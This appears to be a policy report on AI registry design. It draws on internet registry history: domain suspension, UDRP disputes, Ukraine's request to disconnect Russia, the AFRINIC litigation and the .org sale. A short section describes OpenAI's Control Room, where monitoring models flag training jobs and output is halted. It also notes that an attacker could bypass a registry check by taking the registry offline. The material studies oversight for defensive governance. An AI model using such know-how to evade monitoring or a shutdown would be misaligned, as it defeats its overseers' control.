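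Shavit suggests a possible incentive for Chinese companies to register. If the United States and China agreed on permitted uses for restricted chips, and China could prove that its companies kept to them, the United States might be able to relax some of its controls. Chinese companies would then gain access to better chips by registering. The November rule moves in the opposite direction.

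## Revocation of names, addresses and AI deployments

The fourth premise is that withdrawing a registry entry stops the conduct. This is only partly true of internet registries, because they control the records but not the machines.

### What each sanction does

The main sanctions in the domain name system are:

- Suspension: the registrar or registry takes a name out of the DNS, but the registrant still holds it and may get it back into use.
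- Cancellation: the registration ends. Under most generic domains the former holder then has 30 days to recover the name for a fee, and about five days later anyone can register it.
- Transfer: the name goes to someone else, such as a trademark owner who complained about it.
- Loss of accreditation: a registrar can no longer sell names, and its customers move to another registrar.

To suspend a name, the registrar or registry puts a "hold" on it, and the registry stops publishing which servers answer for it. Resolvers that stored the old answer can keep using it until it expires, which takes up to two days for a .com name. After that, visitors who type the name get an error, and email to addresses under it fails. The website's server keeps running, and the site's owner can point a new name at it within minutes.

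Suspension therefore works best when the harm depends on the name itself. A fraudster who has sent a million phishing messages can't change the link in them, so the messages become useless once the name stops working. Suspension also affects everything under the name. If a blogging company's domain is suspended, all its customers' blogs on that domain go down too.

Reclaiming an address block has a weaker effect than revoking a name. The registry can delete the holder's record and withdraw its routing certificate, but most networks still carry routes that have no certificate. If the registry gives the block to a new holder who signs a routing statement for it, networks that filter invalid routes will reject the old holder's announcements. On other networks, the two holders compete for the same traffic. The companies that connect the old holder to the rest of the internet can do much more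 than the registry, because they can refuse to pass on its announcements.

### Protecting customers when a company fails

Withdrawing an intermediary's accreditation can harm thousands of customers who did nothing wrong. In 2007 the registrar RegisterFly collapsed during a dispute between its owners, and customers couldn't renew or move names they had paid for. ICANN ended the company's accreditation, and GoDaddy took over about 850,000 names. The failure led ICANN to set up the escrow programme for registrars' customer records.

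ICANN has a similar arrangement for operators of generic top-level domains. If an operator's name servers are down for a total of four hours in a week, or its registration system for 24 hours, ICANN can hand the domain to an emergency operator it keeps under contract. That company loads the escrowed database and keeps the names working until ICANN finds a permanent successor or closes the domain. ICANN first did this in December 2017, for .wed.

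These protections would be hard to copy for AI. Another company can run a top-level domain from a copy of its database, but customers of a failed AI developer would need someone to take over the model's weights and the hardware to run them. An escrow agent that held the weights of every frontier model would be a target for thieves. If the registry had withdrawn a model because it was dangerous, an emergency operator would be putting that dangerous model back into service. It would be more practical to give customers notice where the risk allowed it, and to require hospitals and other critical users to keep a tested substitute.

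### Cheap review of trademark disputes

Registrants also need protection from mistaken or abusive complaints. Since 1999 the domain name system has had an inexpensive procedure for trademark disputes, the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Everyone who registers a generic domain name agrees to it in the registrar's terms, so it works across borders without a treaty.

A trademark owner must prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant registered and is using it in bad faith. A case goes through these steps:

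1. The owner files a complaint with an approved provider. The busiest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.
2. The registrar locks the name so that the registrant can't move it. The website stays up.
3. The registrant has 20 days to respond.
4. One or three specialists decide the case from the documents, normally within 14 days of their appointment.
5. If the owner wins, the registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision, so that the registrant can go to court.

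The process takes about two months. WIPO has long charged $1,500 for a case with one panellist and up to five names. Panels can order a transfer or a cancellation but can't award damages.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name cases in 2025, up from 6,168 in 2024, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). These totals include disputes under similar policies for country-code domains. WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 cases in 25 years. In one 2025 case, the registrant's use of a domain name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

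Domain Brief's *Die Zahl der UDRP-Entscheidungen steigt im dritten Quartal um 16 Prozent* (2026) reports figures that the law firm GigaLaw compiled for all five UDRP providers. The providers published 2,527 decisions on 4,117 names in the third quarter of 2026. Panels ordered 3,864 names transferred and 57 cancelled, and rejected complaints about the other 196. Trademark owners therefore succeeded on 95% of the names.

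Such a high rate may mean that most complaints are sound, since an owner has little reason to pay for a weak case and many cybersquatters never respond. It may also reflect bias, since the owner chooses the provider and providers therefore have some incentive to please owners. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain traders, has complained for years that the procedure disadvantages registrants, according to Domain Brief's *Die Reform ist vorbereitet, begonnen hat sie niemand* (2026). ICANN planned to start reviewing the policy in 2021 but still hasn't begun.

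Panels can find that a complainant abused the procedure, and did so for 18 names in that quarter. CircleID's *Older Than the Trademark* describes three such cases from 2026, in which companies tried to take names that the holders had registered before the companies had any trademark rights. The finding embarrasses the complainant but carries no fine.

An AI registry could use a procedure like this for narrow questions that documents can settle, such as whether one agent's name imitates another's or whether a developer gave a false address. It would be much less suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous, which requires tests and access to confidential evidence. Two months is also too long to leave a dangerous model running. In an emergency, the registry would have to suspend the model first and review the decision afterwards, so the developer would need a quick hearing. Low fees would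 matter less to a frontier developer, which can afford lawyers, than to the operator of a small agent.

### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

In 2022 Ukraine asked the internet registries to use their power of withdrawal against a whole country. Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February. Four days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby. Fedorov (2022) asked ICANN to:

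- revoke the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or temporarily
- help to revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains
- shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg

Fedorov announced a separate request to RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw the addresses of all its Russian members. He argued that Russian websites were spreading propaganda that had made atrocities possible, and that Russian cyberattacks were preventing Ukrainians and their government from communicating. He thought cutting off the Russian domains would lead people to look elsewhere for reliable information.

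Marby refused on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* quotes his reasons. He said ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions. For country-code domains, it mostly checks requests that come from authorised people within the country concerned, and its policies didn't allow it to disconnect a domain on its own initiative. Marby wrote that acting on one country's request against another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system.

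RIPE NCC refused Ukraine's request on 10 March. Its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, condemned the invasion but said that its members' policies and Dutch law gave the registry no mandate to comply. RIPE NCC (2022) added that withdrawing the registrations would probably have no immediate effect on Russian traffic, because network operators make their own routing decisions. It said withdrawal would also make the source of that traffic harder to identify, including for operators who wanted to block it. Holen promised that Ukrainian members would not lose their addresses if the war prevented them from paying their bills.

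On the same day, more than thirty engineers, politicians and internet officials accepted some of Ukraine's case in a statement, *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022). The group included ICANN's first chief executive and a serving member of its board. They argued that the people who run the internet could not responsibly dismiss a humanitarian crisis without considering how they might respond. They thought military and propaganda agencies could be legitimate targets for sanctions.

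But they opposed almost everything on Fedorov's list. Removing .ru from the root would mainly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, while military networks were unlikely to rely on outside name servers. Russia would probably set up its own root, and other countries might follow. Shutting down particular root servers would achieve nothing, because they hold only copies of a public file. An address holder could keep using withdrawn addresses. Groothuis and colleagues also considered having the registries alter the records that networks use to check routes, which would disrupt chosen networks quickly and precisely. They rejected this because operators might stop using those records, leaving the whole internet less secure.

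They proposed blocklists instead. A new body would publish the addresses and domain names of sanctioned agencies, and any network could choose to block them, as networks already do with sources of spam. This would be far more precise than removing .ru. Their conclusion that blocklists would carry no significant costs or risks is too optimistic, because somebody would still have to decide which agencies had violated international norms. Russian networks would also be unlikely to subscribe, so the propaganda would still reach its audience in Russia.

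ICANN and RIPE NCC were right to refuse this request, since even people who favoured sanctions expected that granting it would harm civilians more than the Russian state. Their lack of a mandate is a weaker argument in the long run because, as Groothuis and colleagues point out, RIPE NCC's members could write a policy for withdrawing addresses from Russian organisations. To avoid the same gap in its rules, an AI registry would need to settle who can order a withdrawal, and on what grounds, before its first crisis.

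### One order applied to five models

Suppose an AI registry concludes that a model can help people build weapons and orders the model's withdrawal. The table shows the estimated outcomes in five cases.

| Case | Speed | Completeness | Harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served only by its developer | Fast (minutes) | High | Medium, or high without notice |
| Open-weight (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Slow (days at hosts, months inside companies) | Low | Medium |
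| Stolen weights | Slow, with no clear end | Very low | Low |
| Used only inside its developer | Fast (seconds to minutes) | High, if someone can check | Low |
| Hosted in a non-cooperating state | Fast abroad, no effect at home | Low | Medium, or high if the whole provider is blocked |

These times start when the people who control the machines agree to comply. Getting them to agree could take much longer. For example, ICANN sent notices to Trustname for three months.

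### Models that only the developer runs

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can stop the model directly, which no domain registry can do to a website. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, explains the steps. Monitoring models check a model's reasoning and actions during training. If they find a serious problem, they send the training job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions. Stored answers can also delay the removal of a domain name, by up to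 two days.

OpenAI built this system for its own research. Its public services run on separate, more centralised infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down, so 35 seconds is not an estimate of how long it would take to withdraw ChatGPT. The figure also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do.

Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is sensible for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some time and money. It would be riskier for a public registry that buyers had to check before every request, as Hadfield's off-switch might require. If the registry's servers failed, either every customer would lose access to AI or the software would have to skip the check. If the software skipped the check, an attacker could get around it by knocking the registry offline. As a compromise, software could rely on a stored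 approval for an hour or so, but every withdrawal could then take up to that long to take effect.

Customers would bear most of the harm from a sudden withdrawal. Developers usually announce weeks or months ahead that they will retire an old model, so that customers can test a replacement. An emergency order would not give customers that time, although some could switch to another model from the same developer.

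Revoking a model used only inside the company that developed it would harm few outsiders, but nobody outside would notice if the model kept running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out testing and close monitoring for models in internal use, and a registry could ask for the records that this monitoring produces. Without those records or an on-site inspector, the registry would have to rely on the developer's statement that the model had been shut down.

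Stopping a model's output leaves its weights on the developer's computers, much as suspension leaves a domain name with its registrant. The developer can restart the model if the order to stop it turns out to be wrong, but it could also do so in secret. Deleting the weights would prevent a secret restart, but it would make mistakes permanent and destroy evidence that investigators might need.

### Recalling an open-weight model

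Moonshot, a Chinese company, made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro public in November 2026. If a registry ordered the model's withdrawal, Moonshot could close its own service, and sites such as Hugging Face could remove the files within days. Neither step would affect copies that people had already downloaded. If 1,000 organisations had copies and 99% obeyed the order, ten would still have the model, and any of them could put it back online.

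The registry would also have to find the models built from a revoked model. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the American coding company Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to build its product Composer 2. Such a product has its own name and weights, so a search for the original's name or hash would miss it.

Recalling an AI model could take years if companies have come to depend on it. In a joint report with the House's committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley's (2026) summary of the warning in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

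The committees themselves put it more carefully. In their foreword, the two chairmen use "years" and "billions" to describe a pattern they saw in earlier Chinese technology. They cite telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee called it a threat in 2012, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. They write that replacing an AI model "can take months of work", but that tracing its derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment. So a company that knows where it uses a model might remove it in months, but a recall across the economy could plausibly take years because many companies wouldn't know where they use it.

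IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for two of the companies the committees investigated. The delivery company DoorDash deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model that was embedded in a larger system could take six months. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. A sudden recall would disrupt services like these, even though neither company is likely to misuse the models.

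Both companies told investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. A domain registrant is linked to ICANN by a chain of contracts, but companies like these have no such link to the developer. The developer therefore has no list of customers to notify and no subscriptions to cancel, and investigators can't reconstruct the list from spending figures.

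The people whom revocation is most needed to stop would have the least reason to comply. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 with a tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Withdrawing the model's registry entry would not have removed the attacker's copy.

A recall could still reduce the number of people who use the model by making it harder for casual users to get. The registry could publish the hashes of recalled files, and hosts and cloud companies could block those files, as networks block addresses on blocklists. But the list would catch only unaltered copies. A registry would have much more influence before release, when it could require a developer to report its plans and wait for safety tests.

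### Stolen weights and uncooperative countries

Someone who steals a model's weights has no registry entry to lose. An order to the developer would shut down the legitimate service while the thief went on using the model. The registry could send the weights' hash to cloud companies, but a thief could alter the file or run it on private hardware. Police might seize that hardware if they found it, though they couldn't be sure there were no other copies. There may be fewer copies to find than after an open release, because thieves may not share the weights freely if they want to sell them or avoid attention. Acting quickly is important because each new copy makes the theft harder to contain.

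If a company hosts a model in a country that rejects the order, the registry can delete the entry and tell buyers elsewhere to stop using the service. Governments that support the order can have their networks block the service within hours. The model would still run in the host country, and users elsewhere could often reach it through a connection that hides their location. Revoking the company's domain name would have little effect, since the company could use another name or have customers connect directly to an IP address.

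The best available order would therefore block the dangerous service abroad and leave the company's other services alone. But some companies run many models behind a single address, and a network that can't distinguish between them has to block all of them or none. Blocking them all would cut off translators and programmers abroad who use the harmless models, while the company's customers at home could still use the dangerous one.

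## The AFRINIC case: a registry paralysed by a dispute with one member

A registry that tries to withdraw an entry may put itself at risk. In 2021 AFRINIC, the address registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, tried to take back about 6.2 million addresses from Cloud Innovation, one of more than 2,000 members. Five years later the company still holds them. AFRINIC went about three years without a working board, says it has spent millions of dollars on lawyers, and faces a petition to dissolve it. The case is the hardest test so far of the fifth premise, independence.

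### How the addresses became worth fighting over

From 2015 to March 2017, AFRINIC was the only regional registry with a large pool of unused IPv4 addresses, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group. AFRINIC gave addresses to members for small annual fees, while buyers on the open market paid about $8 per address in 2017 and $30 in 2021. Anyone who could get addresses from AFRINIC and sell or lease them at market prices could make a great deal of money.

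AFRINIC's first scandal broke in 2019, when Ron Guilmette, an anti-spam campaigner, and journalists in South Africa reported that a long-serving employee had altered the registry's records to divert addresses through shell companies and defunct businesses. Guilmette valued the addresses at more than $50 million. AFRINIC dismissed the employee and referred the matter to the Mauritian authorities.

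Lu Heng, a Chinese entrepreneur, registered Cloud Innovation in the Seychelles, which is in AFRINIC's region, and the company applied to AFRINIC for addresses. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry* says AFRINIC allocated the first of four blocks in July 2013 and the others over the next three years, 6,291,456 addresses in total. The company leases them out. In 2021 the Internet Governance Project reported that Cloud Innovation paid AFRINIC about $10,000 a year and charged customers $2 to $3 per address, and that most of the customers appeared to be in China. At $2 each, leasing every address would bring in about $12.6 million a year, more than 1,200 times the fee.

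### What the contract allowed

After the scandal, AFRINIC audited its records. On 23 June 2020 it told Cloud Innovation that the company's addresses were being used in countries that didn't match the use it had registered. The company denied any breach, and AFRINIC did not pursue the matter until 10 March 2021. It then gave the company a month to explain what services it provided and where, and claimed the right to end the contract and reclaim the addresses "in its sole discretion".

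AFRINIC relies mainly on the agreement Cloud Innovation signed, which lets a member use addresses only for the need it justified in its application. On AFRINIC's reading, a company that obtained addresses for one purpose couldn't lease them to customers elsewhere for another. AFRINIC also cited a bylaw about members providing services within its region. A 2021 message on an ARIN mailing list supported AFRINIC's position and added that the court would have to consider whether there was fraud in the original application. CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* describes measurements linking Cloud Innovation to 81% of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses found in use outside Africa, but the measurements don't establish whether the contract forbade such use.

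Cloud Innovation maintains that it didn't. It argued that the bylaw only defines who qualifies for each type of membership. It said AFRINIC's regional restriction covered only addresses issued after a rationing policy took effect in March 2017, and that it already had all its blocks by then. It also objected that internet providers constantly change how they use addresses, so requiring approval for every change would put AFRINIC in the position of supervising their businesses. Reclaiming the blocks, it added, would cut off thousands of customers who had broken no rule.

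The clause about need is AFRINIC's best argument, but it is too broad. The Internet Governance Project points out that AFRINIC could use it against almost any member, since most providers' needs change, and that no policy said how often AFRINIC could review a member's use. That might not matter much if the penalty were a warning, but AFRINIC was threatening to close the company's business.

The Internet Governance Project puts most of the blame on the policy in dispute. It thinks AFRINIC could never keep cheap addresses inside Africa while the rest of the world paid market prices, and that trying to do so encouraged arbitrage and corruption. The effort would not have secured Africa's growth either, because the continent needs far more addresses than AFRINIC had left and will have to buy them or move to IPv6. The group called the dispute "a fight over crumbs" and accused Cloud Innovation of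 suing to destroy AFRINIC rather than to protect its own legitimate interests.

This is right about the incentive, but the low price probably did more damage than the regional limit. If AFRINIC had dropped the limit and kept its fees, buyers elsewhere would have emptied the pool sooner while paying a fraction of the market price. To prevent this, AFRINIC would also have had to charge more, perhaps by auctioning the addresses, and small African networks would then have been bidding against buyers worldwide.

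### Frozen bank accounts and 59 court cases

Cloud Innovation went to court in March 2021 and won a temporary injunction on 7 April. A judge lifted it on 7 July, on what the company calls a technicality. The next day AFRINIC announced that it was ending the company's membership and gave it 90 days to move its customers. Cloud Innovation filed again within days, and on 15 July AFRINIC promised to leave the addresses alone until the court decided the company's appeal.

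On 23 July, the Supreme Court of Mauritius provisionally froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's accounts at two banks. Cloud Innovation was claiming $1.8 billion in damages and argued that AFRINIC might spend or hide the money it would need to pay them. The court acted before it had heard detailed evidence. The Internet Governance Project thought an injunction protecting the addresses was reasonable but the freeze was not, since AFRINIC was unlikely to flee and thousands of internet providers relied on it.

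The freeze lasted 84 days. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* list records that the order became void on 15 October. By then Cloud Innovation had also asked the court to attach all 6.9 million of AFRINIC's unused addresses, but the request failed within four days. Cloud Innovation next asked for a freeze on $10 million, which would have left AFRINIC $100,000 a month for vital expenses, and the court refused that too.

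The list contains 59 cases from June 2020 to October 2023, of which Cloud Innovation brought 32. It lost or withdrew many of them, including the appeal. AFRINIC's chief executive at the time, Kayihura (2022), told members in *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update* that the court had dismissed the appeal on 14 February 2022. But Cloud Innovation also won a new injunction, which it had requested in December 2021. A company can keep its addresses as long as one such order is in force, even if it loses most of its cases.

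AFRINIC calls this litigation frivolous and vexatious. Lu (2022) told European network operators in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius* that a judge had found Cloud Innovation was not vexatious and had every right to protect its legal position. Lu is a party to the dispute, but the company was entitled to ask a court whether AFRINIC could end its business. The company's attempts to attach AFRINIC's money and unused addresses are much harder to justify as self-defence.

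### From the loss of the board to a new election

AFRINIC had no working board from 2022. The lawsuits stopped it from holding elections and making policy, according to the Internet Governance Project (2025). In March 2023 Cloud Innovation itself asked the court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company. The court did so on 12 September 2023. The receiver had to preserve AFRINIC's assets, organise an election and make it possible to appoint a chief executive, according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa’s Internet Resources?* Gowtamsingh Dabee took over as receiver in February 2025.

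Before the election, ICANN learned that Cloud Innovation appeared in Mauritius's company records as a "registered member", a category AFRINIC's bylaws associate with directors. ICANN asked the court to replace the committee vetting candidates. On 19 June 2025 the court ruled that ICANN had no standing to do so and criticised it for delaying a vote that AFRINIC needed. The Internet Governance Project also called ICANN's intervention an overreach.

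The vote four days later gave ICANN's concerns more weight. AFRINIC's bylaws let a member carry proxies for at most five others, but the election rules set no limit on powers of attorney. One party, which is not named, claimed to represent nearly half of all members, according to *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025), a briefing co-written by ISPA, South Africa's association of internet providers. A member that came to vote in person found that somebody else was already voting on its behalf. The nominations committee suspended the election that afternoon, and the receiver annulled it two days later.

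In July Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to wind up AFRINIC, which would dissolve it under a liquidator. According to BTW Media, the company argues that AFRINIC is beyond reform and that a neutral registry such as RIPE NCC or ARIN should take over its work. BTW Media's account is best read as the company's own statement, because ICANN (2025) says Cloud Innovation's chief executive funds the outlet, which had published more than 50 articles on AFRINIC in two weeks. ICANN described the petition as a single member's latest attempt to gain control of AFRINIC for commercial reasons.

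Mauritius's prime minister made AFRINIC a "declared company" on 18 July, which shields it from being wound up while an inspector investigates. According to the official notice, reproduced on an Internet Society mailing list, the process that put AFRINIC into receivership was "legally questionable". The protection was useful, but it came from a government decision rather than from the registry system. Other African governments have since backed a plan by Smart Africa, an alliance of states, for more state oversight.

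AFRINIC held a new election in September 2025 under better rules. All voting took place online, without proxies or powers of attorney, and AFRINIC planned to publish the list of voters so that members could check who was voting on their behalf. Members elected a board, and AFRINIC calls the turnout unprecedented.

### The dispute over the members' register

The election didn't end the litigation. By March 2026 Cloud Innovation was contesting the new directors' appointment, the receiver's authority to approve new address allocations and his request to leave his post. On 14 May the court issued an interim order against the company over a publication that said judges had approved the leasing of AFRINIC addresses, according to AFRINIC (2026). The same day the court let ICANN join the winding-up case as a party.

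Late in 2026 the two sides were arguing over a different list, the register of members that AFRINIC must keep under Mauritian company law. It matters because a member in this legal sense may be able to vote, help appoint directors and exercise other powers over the company. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, sets out the sequence:

1. On 11 June 2025 the court ordered AFRINIC to add Cloud Innovation to the register as a member. The receiver promised in writing to correct AFRINIC's records within 15 days.
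2. On 19 June, in the ruling on ICANN's challenge, the judge described the company as simply a resource member, meaning one that holds addresses.
3. On 2 October 2026 Cloud Innovation took steps to enforce the June order, and an entry dated 9 October appeared in the government's company records.
4. On 29 October the receiver demanded that the registrar of companies remove the entry. He sent copies to the prime minister and other officials.

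AFRINIC thinks the ruling of 19 June limits what the earlier order gave Cloud Innovation. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, Lu replies that the "registered member" label was wrong, but that correcting it didn't end the company's membership. He argues that if the order is unclear to the receiver, the receiver should ask the court, not ministers. He adds that the court appointed a receiver at the request of Cloud Innovation as a member, and that the present board resulted from that receivership. It would be awkward for AFRINIC to deny the membership now.

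Lu has good reason to say the question belongs in court, since only a court can say how its own orders fit together. But the dispute is already more than five years old. The 2025 orders arose from the petition that Cloud Innovation filed in May 2021, in which it sought $1.8 billion.

The winding-up petition is still pending. Citing an unnamed judge, CircleID reports that the petition should return to court in February 2027, but it found no published order setting the date. Meanwhile, AFRINIC is trying to work normally. According to AFRINIC, its November 2026 meeting in Cape Town had six draft policies to discuss.

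### What nine interviewees blamed

In *AfriNIC*, Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026), students at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, tested two hypotheses about the crisis. The first was that the lack of an international legal framework leaves regional registries exposed once addresses become valuable. The second was that decision-making by consensus can't resolve serious conflicts in poorer regions. The students contacted 72 people and interviewed nine of them in March and April 2026, including technical insiders, academics and policy experts. They sorted the answers by theme and compared them with court rulings and AFRINIC's own documents.

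The researchers found strong evidence that legal exposure contributed to AFRINIC's collapse. AFRINIC serves a continent but is an ordinary company under Mauritian law, with no immunity and no independent arbitrator to hear disputes. The researchers add that legal exposure alone wouldn't have caused the collapse. Interviewees described vague bylaws, earlier corruption and a chief executive whose contract ran out with no successor ready. One said AFRINIC filled board seats by region rather than merit, and recalled a director who never attended a meeting.

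The interviews only partly confirmed the second hypothesis. Most interviewees still preferred a registry run by its members and the technical community to one run by governments, provided it had stronger institutions. One interviewee defended the regional limit that the Internet Governance Project criticises, saying it was meant to keep prices low for African networks by excluding buyers from other regions.

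The study is more useful for identifying plausible causes than for ranking them. Nine people out of 72 is a small and possibly unusual group, and none of the anonymous descriptions identifies a representative of Cloud Innovation. Barhoumi and colleagues also suggest that Western registries survived similar pressure because they had more money and friendlier courts, but they studied only AFRINIC and acknowledge that a comparison of all five registries is still needed.

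### How to remove a regional registry

ICANN recognised AFRINIC in April 2005 under ICP-2, the policy on new regional registries that its board had adopted on 4 June 2001. The policy lists ten criteria for recognition but has no procedure for withdrawing it, as Domain Brief's *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert* explains. In 2025 ICANN could threaten AFRINIC with a compliance review, but it was therefore unclear what would happen if AFRINIC failed it.

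The proposed replacement is the RIR Governance Document, the draft by Potter and colleagues' council. (RIR stands for regional internet registry.) The version published in September 2026 would let ICANN derecognise a registry as follows:

1. An audit, due every five years, or a special compliance review finds that the registry has seriously failed to meet its obligations.
2. ICANN and the registries write a rehabilitation plan, and the failing registry gets a set time to fix the problems.
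3. If it doesn't, ICANN asks the other registries for their assessments. It can go ahead only if two thirds of them agree, which means three out of four.
4. ICANN publishes its decision, the documents behind it and a plan for transferring the work.

If a registry can't provide its services, ICANN and two thirds of the registries could also bring in an emergency operator for up to 90 days. An earlier draft required unanimity. The affected registry could itself ask for an emergency operator, for example after a natural disaster.

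To guard against abuse of the process, the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 3* would require members who want a compliance review to show that at least one of them had first tried the registry's own procedures. It would also bar amendments to the document while an emergency operator was in place or a derecognition proposal was pending.

The draft was not in force when the NRO, the registries' joint body, published it. The council had passed it to the NRO's executive in July 2026, and the executive still had to work out with ICANN and the registries how to finalise it, according to APNIC's *ASO AC delivers Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document to NRO EC* (2026).

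These rules would have helped AFRINIC, but perhaps not enough. It lacked a board for about twelve times the 90-day limit. A successor would also need AFRINIC's data, and a Mauritian court might forbid AFRINIC from handing it over. Derecognition is even less suitable when a lawsuit has caused the failure. It punishes the registry and its other members, while the litigant may face a new registry with no history of the dispute, so there is good reason to try rehabilitation first.

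AFRINIC is also trying to fix its rules. CircleID's *AFRINIC’s Constitution Is Africa’s Next Internet Stress Test* describes a proposed constitution that could limit both capture by outsiders and the power of insiders. Cloud Innovation has objected to creating a committee to review the bylaws.

### Preparing an AI registry for its first lawsuit

Cloud Innovation had good financial reasons to keep suing even if it usually lost. Suppose a case cost $500,000 and had a one in ten chance of letting it keep the addresses for another year, which would bring in $12.6 million of leasing income. The expected gain would be $1.26 million before legal costs. AFRINIC had little to gain financially from winning, because whoever received the addresses next would also have paid it only a small fee.

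The imbalance would be much greater for frontier AI. A developer that earned $10 billion a year from one model would lose about $27 million for each day of suspension. If its lawyers delayed the order by a week, they would save the company $192 million, possibly more than the registry's annual budget. An AI registry should therefore expect a lawsuit whenever it tries to remove an important model.

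An AI registry could lower the stakes of a dispute by using smaller penalties first. AFRINIC went from sending letters to reclaiming all of the member's addresses, when it might have refused further allocations or demanded better records. An AI registry could fine a developer or stop it from adding customers, and reserve full withdrawal for real danger. Clear grounds for each penalty would also leave less to argue about in court than AFRINIC's clause on need.

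The choice of legal seat matters because a single court could freeze AFRINIC's accounts. Several of the people Barhoumi and colleagues interviewed want AFRINIC to leave Mauritius. Moving would help if courts in the new country gave the registry a hearing before freezing its money and decided cases quickly. It wouldn't prevent lawsuits elsewhere. Cloud Innovation also obtained an injunction in the Seychelles, although Mauritius had not recognised it, according to AFRINIC's list.

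International organisations often have immunity from national courts, usually under a treaty. Full immunity would have saved AFRINIC from the freeze, but it would have left Cloud Innovation with no independent judge when AFRINIC claimed sole discretion over its business. A better arrangement would protect the registry's database and operating funds from seizure and let an independent arbitrator review its decisions. For an AI registry, the arbitrator would need to rule within days, and a model suspended as dangerous should stay offline until the ruling.

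Reserves are useful only if the registry can spend them. AFRINIC had money, but the freeze covered its accounts at both banks. An AI registry could keep a year's running costs and a legal fund in a separate trust in another country. The trust's rules would have to prevent the registry from using the money as ordinary income and a claimant from treating it as the registry's property.

A successor plan needs an up-to-date copy of the records, an organisation already under contract to take over, and registrants who have agreed in advance to the transfer. ICANN has long had such arrangements for domain names, but in July 2025 it was still asking AFRINIC's receiver about the state of the address registry's backups, more than two weeks after he had promised to find out. An AI registry's records would be more sensitive than a list of address holders because they might include dangerous test results,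 so the copy would need strong encryption and the successor would need suitable security.

The law would also have to specify what happens to new applications while a registry is paralysed. AFRINIC's existing members could keep using their addresses, but a developer with a new model might be unable to launch it if the law banned unregistered models. If the law let the model launch anyway, a developer that wanted to avoid the checks would gain by paralysing the registry. If the law made everyone wait, established developers would gain from the paralysis because it would keep rivals out. A standby operator that could process applications within days would remove much of the incentive to paralyse the registry.

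## Capture by industry and by governments

AFRINIC's troubles came from one member's lawsuits. A registry can also lose its independence without ever going to court, if it starts to serve somebody's private or national interest instead of the purpose set out in its rules. A decision that pleases a company or a government isn't enough to prove capture, because the decision may also be right. The evidence to look for depends on who has the influence:

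- Companies the registry oversees: it repeatedly gives them favourable terms over strong objections, and its reasons are weak.
- Insiders: staff or directors profit from decisions they took part in, as an AFRINIC employee allegedly did by diverting addresses.
- Litigants: the registry gives way because it can't afford to go on, although no court has found it in the wrong.
- Governments: the registry does what a government wants without a reason that its own rules recognise.

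### The attempted sale of .org

The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a non-profit that belongs to the Internet Society, runs .org. Until 2019 its contract with ICANN capped price increases at 10% a year. ICANN removed the cap when it renewed the contract that June, which brought .org into line with almost all other generic domains. More than 3,000 people and organisations had commented on the plan, nearly all of them against it. PIR said in *PIR Welcomes Renewed .ORG Agreement* that it had no specific plans to change its prices.

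That November, PIR announced that Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, had agreed to buy it for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Under the deal, PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt, almost four times its yearly revenue. A former ICANN chief executive was advising Ethos. Many registrants suspected that ICANN had removed the price cap to suit a buyer, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

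PIR's contract required ICANN's written consent for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN received more than 30 letters about the sale, and protesters brought a petition to its offices in Los Angeles. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises the state's non-profits, urged ICANN to refuse and warned that he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community. ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April.

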